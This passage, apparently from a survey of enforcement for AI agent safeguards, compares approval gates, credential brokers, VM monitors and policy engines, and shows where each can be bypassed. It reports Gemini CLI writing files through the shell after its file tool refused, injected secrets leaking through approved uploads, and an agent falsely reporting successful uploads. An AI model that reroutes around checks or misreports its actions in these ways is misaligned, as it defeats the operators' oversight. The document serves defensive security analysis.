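A rejection can fail to stop an action even without a parallel branch. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replayed public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and compared what happened after approval and after rejection. Of 59 comparable workflows, four carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three sent a message, queued a video or published a post without checking the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, which recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so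 a search for missing approval steps would not have found the fault.

The same researchers found approvals that had no effect. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when two approvals were sent back together, only one of the two actions ran. A newer release of CrewAI skipped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, although it stopped all 672 rejected ones. A test that checks only that rejected actions are blocked would miss these failures, and a customer could be left without a refund that the record lists as approved.

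### SoundGate

Khan argues that if branches run in parallel and a pause stops only its own branch, there are three options. The framework can make the other branches wait, which loses the benefit of parallelism. It can let them act, which is the leak. Or a separate component can hold each action until there is a decision on it, as Khan's repair, SoundGate, does. SoundGate could have been part of a framework, but as a separate process it can serve several frameworks and does not depend on each one fixing its scheduler.

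The developer puts a wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool that has effects. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action (such as "refund for order 123"), and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this run has already had a release for this key, refuse the action as a duplicate.
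3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper performs the action only after a release. In the refund example, the developer would also mark the e-mail as needing approval, so it would wait while any lookups continued. The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats an action; otherwise, SoundGate treats the repetition as a new action.

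With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. To test whether it obstructs legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval. SoundGate released all 20 writes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that typically took 37 seconds. In a separate test, saving each decision to disk before answering, so that the decision survives a crash, took about 7 to 11 milliseconds. If the wrapper cannot reach SoundGate, it refuses the action.

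### Forcing network traffic through the gate

With wrappers alone, SoundGate is still a managed path, because a tool that the developer forgot to wrap acts without a check. Khan therefore built two ways for the Linux kernel to block such a tool's network traffic:

- A network namespace gives the tool its own isolated view of the network, in which it can reach only SoundGate.
- A set of eBPF programs refuses traffic from the tool to any address except SoundGate's. They check both new connections and messages sent without a connection, the kind that ActPlane missed in the guardscope study.

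With either method, a forgotten tool gets an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. The developer can notice that error much more easily than an unchecked payment. In the earlier notation, the kernel removes the unchecked network paths from P.

All five Python frameworks passed their repair tests inside such a namespace, but the tests used scripted actions that needed no outside service. SoundGate returns a verdict but does not carry out the action, so a real deployment would also need a component outside the confined process to send an approved payment to the bank. Khan suggests running the gate as a proxy in front of a tool server, which could fill this role.

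Neither method covers effects that do not use the network. A tool can write a file that another program acts on, send a message to a program on the same machine, or change memory it shares with another program. The check covers these channels only if developers wrap every tool, unless they add a further restriction. Khan tested a seccomp profile that blocks all three channels. An unwrapped test tool succeeded on every channel without the profile and on none with it. The profile blocks all file writes, so Khan also tested Landlock, a Linux feature that can allow writes in one folder and refuse them elsewhere.

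SoundGate also has to trust the wrapper. It receives a key and a statement of whether the action needs approval, but it does not inspect what the tool then sends. A faulty wrapper could mark a payment as needing no approval, or send a different amount from the one the operator approved (a check-use mismatch). Khan's threat model excludes compromised tools and wrappers.

### What Khan proved and what Khan tested

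The proofs cover a mathematical model of SoundGate's rules. They show that the model never releases a rejected action, never releases the same action twice in a run, releases nothing from a cancelled run, and holds actions that need approval until a decision arrives. The main safety conditions hold for any number of runs and actions. A separate exhaustive search of a smaller version found no violation in about 75 million states.

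Khan tested whether the Rust program matches this model but did not prove it. The test sent 12 million random operations to both, and their answers and resulting states never differed. A separate tool ran the program's actual code through every possible ordering of two competing threads in three small scenarios.

This work found two errors that ordinary tests had missed. The more serious one let a tool resubmit a held action and mark it as no longer needing approval. SoundGate released the action, and a later approval released it again.

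The proofs do not cover the wrappers, the kernel's network restrictions or the code that carries messages to SoundGate. Khan tested these parts, for example by sending SoundGate 180,000 malformed messages, none of which produced a release. The proofs assume that every action goes through SoundGate, so they give no evidence that it does.

### A broker that holds the only credentials

SoundGate restricts the process that acts, whereas *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) restricts whose requests the resource accepts. It is designed for cloud infrastructure, where an agent might try to open a firewall port. Only a separate program, the broker, has credentials for making changes, and the cloud service rejects changes from anyone else. The agent may still reach the service by a route that no hook covers, such as a script, but the service will reject the change.

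Before the broker acts, a separate approval system has to review the proposed change and sign a certificate. The certificate states the operation, the target and the parameters, and it expires after a set time. The broker then works as follows:

1. It verifies the signature and expiry date, and compares the request with the certificate.
2. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate or changed the policy since.
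3. It compares the target's current state with its state at the time of approval.
4. It marks the certificate as used, so that nobody can use it again.
5. It obtains a short-lived credential for this operation, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

The third step addresses a fault that Deng and colleagues found in another framework, Agno. In their test, a bank transfer was approved on the condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead. The broker's comparison makes such errors less likely but cannot rule them out, because the cloud service may return an outdated state.

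Some cloud permission systems cannot limit a credential to a particular port number. The request then has to pass through the broker's own proxy, which compares the request's details with the certificate just before forwarding the request. The comparison therefore doesn't depend, as SoundGate's does, on a wrapper in the agent.

The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, and 137 milliseconds to firewall changes at Amazon's cloud service. Querying the current state and obtaining the credential took most of this time. The delay is acceptable for occasional firewall changes but would be too long for rapid automatic adjustments.

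He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent cannot change production systems without a valid certificate. The proof assumes that no agent has another usable credential and that the services reject every identity outside the broker's path. Most of the difficulty is in meeting these two conditions, because one old service account with permission to make changes, or one password left in a configuration file, would let an agent bypass the broker.

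Their experiments injected nine kinds of fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the system refused every case. The faults were bad certificates, outdated approvals and similar problems in requests that reached the broker or its proxy. The experiments did not test a direct call to the cloud service with a leftover credential.

The broker controls changes but not disclosures. Agents keep permission to read the systems they work on, so another control has to limit where they can send what they read.

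### Kairos and held effects

The broker protects services whose owners can change who has access, but a coding agent also acts on files and on websites that accept requests from anyone. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine has three channels to the outside: the project's working folder, the network and the user's terminal. A monitor outside the machine controls the folder and the network. Whether the agent edits a project file with a tool or through a script, the monitor receives the same kind of file operation.

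Kairos can also postpone a decision. In one example, a guide on the web leads a coding agent to install a script that will run before every commit. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, so refusing them all would prevent useful work, but this one is malicious. Kairos handles it in four steps:

1. The monitor stores the script in a temporary layer over the working folder. The agent can use the script, but the real folder does not change.
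2. The agent continues and makes a commit, which runs the script inside the virtual machine.
3. The script tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and the monitor refuses.
4. A reviewer, which can be a language model or a person, examines the record of these events and discards the script.

The monitor can also hold a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply, but only if the agent does not need the real one. If the agent needs the contents of a web page, for example, the decision has to come before the request goes out. After a release, the monitor sends the held request or applies the held file change itself, which a monitor that can only halt a program cannot do. No wrapper then has to repeat the action correctly.

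Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no file or network effect becomes permanent without a release, even if the agent is hostile. They assume that the virtual machine has no other channels and that the isolation software, the monitor and the host computer work correctly. They also assume that the language model provider does not help the attacker, because the monitor allows traffic from the agent to the provider. Running the model inside the virtual machine would make this last assumption unnecessary.

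The guarantee does not cover whether the monitor releases the right effects. Its policy releases an effect if the values that direct it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the effect sends no sensitive data to an unapproved destination. The monitor recognises these values by comparing text, so a hostile agent could disguise a secret by encoding it. The reviewer decides the cases the policy leaves open. Malicious text may persuade the reviewer to release an effect, but the reviewer cannot overrule the policy's refusals.

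On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. When the monitor refused effects the policy could not approve, instead of holding them for review, the agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded about as rarely. On another benchmark, whose attacker rewrites its instructions after each failure, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

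These results measure the monitor's decisions, not the isolation. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so the researchers used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for the monitor. They measured only the speed of the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. The claim that a script cannot bypass the monitor rests on the virtual machine's design.

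Holding effects can also disrupt the agent's work, because later steps may depend on something that has not happened. In a set of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their usual success, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. If the reviewer refuses a held effect, the monitor can discard the file changes but cannot erase the stand-in reply from the agent's context, so it has to notify the agent that the action never took place.

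## How a gap limits what may be claimed for a check

SoundGate's proofs hold only if every action goes through it, and the cloud broker and Kairos depend on similar conditions. People can easily quote the result of such a proof without its condition, which turns a claim about a policy engine into a claim about what an agent can do. The second claim needs different evidence.

### Four claims of increasing strength

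In the earlier example, a hook on `write_file` protects a settings file outside the project folder, and `run_shell` has no hook. The developer could make four claims about this protection:

1. *Decision claim*: the policy engine gives the answer that the written policy requires, for every request it receives.
2. *Hook claim*: the harness sends every `write_file` call to the engine before running it, and obeys a refusal.
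3. *Path claim*: every path by which the program can change the settings file goes through a valid check.
4. *Effect claim*: the program cannot make a forbidden change to the settings file.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | With `run_shell` uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A proof, or tests against the written policy | Can still be true |
| Hook | A review of the code that calls the engine, including errors and time limits, and a second record that refused writes did not happen | Can still be true |
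| Path | A list of every path to the file, with a valid check on each or a reason why the path is closed | False |
| Effect | The evidence for the path claim, plus evidence that the policy forbids every harmful change and that the program cannot alter the check | False |

The hook claim does not establish the path claim, because the hook claim is about paths in M and the path claim is that M = P. Better evidence for the decision claim or the hook claim does not close this gap, because neither is about `run_shell`.

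A claim about an effect can also be true without any check. A computer with no network connection cannot leak data over a network, whatever its policy engine does. The evidence for that claim has to show that the computer has no connection.

### Proved decisions and assumed paths

Even the decision claim can be hard to establish, especially if permissions run out. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The engine searches its permissions in order, and the permission to delete B comes before the permission to delete A. If an administrator widens the B permission to cover either object and the agent deletes A first, that deletion uses up the widened permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time. Testing requests one at a time would miss both problems.

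Agenra is a policy language with an enforcement core written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Agenra can certify that a new version of a policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old version permitted. The researchers wrote 51 policy changes to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the required workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report preserved every workflow but also allowed the agent to send the report twice.

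The proofs cover the Lean core. Python code around it translates the policy, passes each call to the core and runs the tool. The guarantees assume that this code runs exactly the call that the core approved, and that nothing modifies the monitor or the route from the monitor to the tool. Agenra does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so hostile code in the same process could break these assumptions. Shivakumar and colleagues list complete mediation among the premises they do not prove. In one test, they left deletion out of a tool's registered effects, and the core allowed the tool to perform a deletion.

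Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for the guarantee they give for their engine, FORGE: complete mediation and faithful observation. Faithful observation means that the facts given to the engine correctly describe what has happened. For example, one FORGE policy blocks an e-mail to an outsider if the e-mail may depend on both an untrusted document and a secret file. If FORGE's record lacks the link between the secret file and the e-mail, the engine applies the policy correctly to incomplete facts and allows the e-mail.

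FORGE places its checks in the functions that run an agent's tools and in common libraries for web requests. Agent code can bypass these checks by opening a network connection directly, and Palumbo and colleagues offer no guarantee for code that does this.

An uncovered path also affected FORGE's results on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. With a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the model, 14.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked every harmful call. Excluding those, 0.2 percent succeeded, all in the agent's final text answer, which FORGE did not check.

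### Complete mediation "under the deployment model"

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a proxy between a language model and its MCP tool servers. ARM addresses a leak that most checks don't cover. If an agent asks to read a protected salary record and the policy refuses, the refusal reveals that the record exists, and the agent can pass this on in a message that the policy permits. The path claim, that a check ran on every action, can then be true while the effect claim, that the information did not get out, is false. ARM therefore treats a refusal as a possible influence on the next tool call and blocks that call. This can block harmless calls and miss a leak that happens later.

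Chinaei writes that ARM has all three properties of a reference monitor. The argument for complete mediation is that ARM is the only proxy between the model and the tool servers, so under the deployment model "there is no alternative path". But later in the paper, Chinaei writes that complete mediation depends on the operator routing all tool calls through ARM, which is "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee".

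With this qualification the claim is correct, but an operator can learn little from it about a particular installation. ARM checks every action if every action is a tool call that goes through ARM, but the operator still has to establish that the agent has no other way to act. This may be difficult, since in guardscope's analysis a gateway in front of every tool server was certain to check only three of 15 action paths. Chinaei also lists running code among the actions that ARM controls, and a program that ARM allows to start can then act without another tool call.

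Chinaei tested ARM with three hand-built attacks, each aimed at a feature that a simpler version of the monitor lacked. ARM stopped all three, and the simpler version stopped none. Another 45 tests covered ARM's record of past actions and its engine. These results support the decision claim, but none of the tests looked for a way around the proxy. The hook claim, that ARM checks every tool call routed through it, would describe the system more accurately.

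### Non-bypassability in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, require developers to argue for the path claim. Under the security architecture family of requirements (ADV_ARC), developers must design a product so that nothing can bypass its security functions and untrusted programs cannot tamper with them. They must also give evaluators a written description of the design that demonstrates this.

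Evaluators want to draw conclusions about a product by examining only the parts that enforce its security. Without a sound architecture, they would have to examine everything the product does. Guidance from the standard's development board quotes this as the reason for the family (CCDB, 2014).

A reviewer can study the hook on `write_file` by itself only if the program has no other path to the settings file. If `run_shell` is available, the reviewer would also have to study every command the program might run. The whole evaluation therefore depends on the hook being impossible to bypass, and making the hook small and testing it well does not make up for a path around it.

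How hard it is to argue that a check cannot be bypassed depends on the product. JIL's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC)* (2021) covers smart cards and similar devices, which have few interfaces. The argument is much harder to make for a coding agent that can write and run its own programs.

### What a hook stops at 90 percent coverage

If the path claim is false, the hook may still stop most forbidden attempts. How many it stops depends on the share that crosses it and on how well it handles them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program makes 1,000 forbidden attempts, that 90 percent of them cross the hook, and that the hook stops 99 percent of those. Then

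share stopped = 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891,

or 89.1 percent. Of the 109 attempts that succeed, 9 got past the hook and 100 never reached it. A perfect hook would stop 90 percent, which is only nine more attempts. Raising coverage from 90 to 95 percent, with the same imperfect hook, would stop about 50 more.

A success rate calculated from the hook's log would be too high. The log contains only the 900 attempts that crossed the hook, of which 891 failed, so even a careful reviewer would calculate that the check succeeded 99 percent of the time.

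Like the earlier estimate for mistaken writes, the calculation assumes that the choice of path does not depend on the hook. This assumption fails for an adversary who deliberately chooses the open path, and the hook cannot stop that adversary.

An agent that keeps trying falls between these cases. If it picks a path at random each time, with the same odds as before, the probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.891¹⁰, or about 32 percent. The agent therefore succeeds at least once in about 68 percent of cases.

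### What tests without a failure show

The 99 percent in this example would have to come from testing. If a check fails on a share p of randomly drawn tests, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is about 4.9 percent. After 300 tests without a failure, an operator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

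| Tests, none of which failed | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the limits for 2, 14 and 36 tests, the sizes of its experiments. It cautions that the limits apply only to the tasks tested.

Similarly, the limit from the 300 tests holds only for the distribution they came from. If every test calls `write_file`, no number of tests can reveal the gap at `run_shell`. Random tests can also miss rare inputs on a covered path, as Shaw's hand-written cases missed the very large integers that made Oathpost's hook skip its check. An attacker can look for such inputs deliberately.

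Skilled attackers can search for gaps that random tests would miss, but their failure to find any is also weak evidence. In the early 1970s, groups known as tiger teams tested the security of computer systems by trying to break into them. Anderson questioned the value of this because the results depended so much on the team's skill and experience. Other flaws might remain after developers fixed the ones a team had found. If a team found nothing, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". At that time, no tiger team was known to have failed. A successful attack is much more informative, because a single uncovered path disproves the path claim.

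### An audit of agent defences

In October 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, used Anderson's three requirements to grade eleven kinds of defence for AI agents. Five of them show the pattern:

| Defence | Non-bypassable | Tamperproof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training a model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
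| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four defences that work through the model's input failed the tamperproofness test, because untrusted text enters the model alongside the rules and can override them. All seven defences outside the model passed the first two tests.

The grade for hooks is generous. Li and colleagues write that a check outside the model is non-bypassable "only for the path it covers". That supports the claim about hooks, but Anderson's requirement is broader, covering every reference to a protected resource.

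Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, ran in fresh containers with the same language model. In the least restrictive permission mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder. A shell command could write there in all three agents. When the model was free to choose its actions, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. An estimate of the check's effectiveness would be far too optimistic here if it assumed that the choice of path was unrelated to the check.

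The "yes" for tamperproofness also depends on the setup. In the same mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files. Li and colleagues did not test whether the agents would apply those edits, though Claude Code normally applies changes to its hook settings.

A test of network access shows why a path claim should not rest on a model's behaviour. When a script replaced the model, a shell command reached an internal server under all three agents. With the real model, Codex CLI reached the server in five of five runs, Gemini CLI in one and Claude Code in none. The model in Claude Code never tried, so its result does not show whether anything would have stopped it. Li and colleagues calculate that even five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent, so they report only that no exception occurred.

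The audit also compares agents with operating systems on 116 textbook mechanisms. Li and colleagues found that 11 work much the same way in agents, 14 work differently, 65 are missing, and 26 exist but are weakly enforced. They consider weak enforcement, which includes checks that another path can bypass, the most dangerous result because the system appears protected. However, 84 of the 116 verdicts rest only on analysis of documentation and design.

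### Combined defences and a reopened path

Singh and Srinivasa's November 2026 case study examined what happens when developers combine several controls. Their coding agent had to carry out small tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. Attackers hid instructions in files the agent read, such as an instruction to include a secret in the upload.

The study used three main controls. A guard checked each tool call, including the destination of any upload. A sandbox blocked all network access and made protected files read-only. Because the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads, a mediator outside it sent the uploads the guard had approved. In the last configuration, the mediator also refused any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file.

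| Controls | Harmful attacks, pilot (of 14) | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot (of 8) | Harmful attacks, larger set (of 36) | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with the content check | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented every observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. Adding the mediator allowed those uploads again but also reopened the path for disclosing secrets. With all three controls in place, the agent disclosed secrets as often as with the guard alone, twice in the pilot and four times in the larger set. The sandbox still prevented changes to protected files, but it no longer helped prevent disclosure.

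These uploads did pass through a check, but the guard examined only where each request was going, so its approval did not cover the data being sent. Singh and Srinivasa summarise this as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". The content check only partly fixed the problem. In two runs of one task, it missed the secret value because the upload left out the rest of the line.

The evidence for an effect claim can also have gaps. In a separate set of 72 runs, the researchers searched the received data for encoded copies of the secret. Their detector found five copies but missed three, which the researchers found later by decoding the data. Including those three raised the number of harmful attacks with the guard alone from two of six to four of six.

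They repeated the test with two existing products, using SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. With both products and the mediator in place, two of seven valid attack runs disclosed a secret. Five more attack runs had no valid result because a language model that judged some of the calls had failed. Singh and Srinivasa left those runs unscored and noted that the true count could be from two to seven of twelve. Counting the unscored runs as blocked attacks would have made the defence look better than the evidence supported.

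An agent's own account is not good evidence either. In another experiment, the mediator refused four uploads because their contents did not exactly match an approved message, but the agent reported a successful upload each time. Two of the four were harmless and differed from the approved message only in how they represented a line break. In four further runs, a more tolerant rule let the harmless uploads through and still refused the attacks.

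All these experiments used one model and a few hand-written attacks, so the counts do not estimate how often such defences fail in practice. The experiments do show that adding a control can reduce the protection that the others provide.

### What a partial check is worth

A check with a known gap can still stop mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that search US drug labels for evidence of side effects. The policy required a supervisor's approval before each agent could use the label database. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, and they still answered all 15 questions correctly. The average run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds, partly because agents had to request approval and try again after a refusal. Nobody was attacking the system, so the agents had little reason to look for another path.

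Partial checks also produce useful records. ARM, for example, logs every decision and the reason for it, along with the tool's name and arguments, which can help an investigator reconstruct what happened on the covered path.

A partial check can also make an attack harder. In Singh and Srinivasa's larger set, the guard alone cut the number of harmful attacks from 12 to 6. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who studied the guard might do better. The added difficulty may also be small or temporary. Finding the Next.js flaw took research, but once its details were public, anyone could exploit it by adding one line to a request.

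These benefits are good reasons to keep a partial check, provided that nobody removes a stronger control because of it, but they do not support an effect claim.

### A model claim

Singh and Srinivasa list each of their conclusions with its main evidence and its limits. A claim about a check can follow the same pattern by naming the effect, the paths, the adversary, what happens when the check fails, and the evidence. For the hook on `write_file`, with invented details, it could read:

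> In version 4.2, the hook refuses changes to the settings file that the agent requests through `write_file`. It does not check `run_shell`, which can also change the file, and nobody has searched for other paths. The hook is there to catch mistakes and does not protect against an attacker or an agent that turns to `run_shell` after a refusal. If the policy engine does not answer within two seconds, the harness refuses the write. We tested 300 forbidden writes, drawn at random from variations on last month's `write_file` calls. The hook refused all of them, and a separate kernel record confirmed that the file did not change. For calls of this kind, the failure rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

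The operator could make a stronger claim if the kernel denied the agent's account, and every program it starts, permission to change the settings file. The claim could then cover `run_shell` and a hostile agent. Supporting it would require checking the account's permissions, reviewing any more privileged program that the agent could ask to change the file, and assuming that the kernel enforces its rules correctly. The 300 tests of `write_file` would add very little support.
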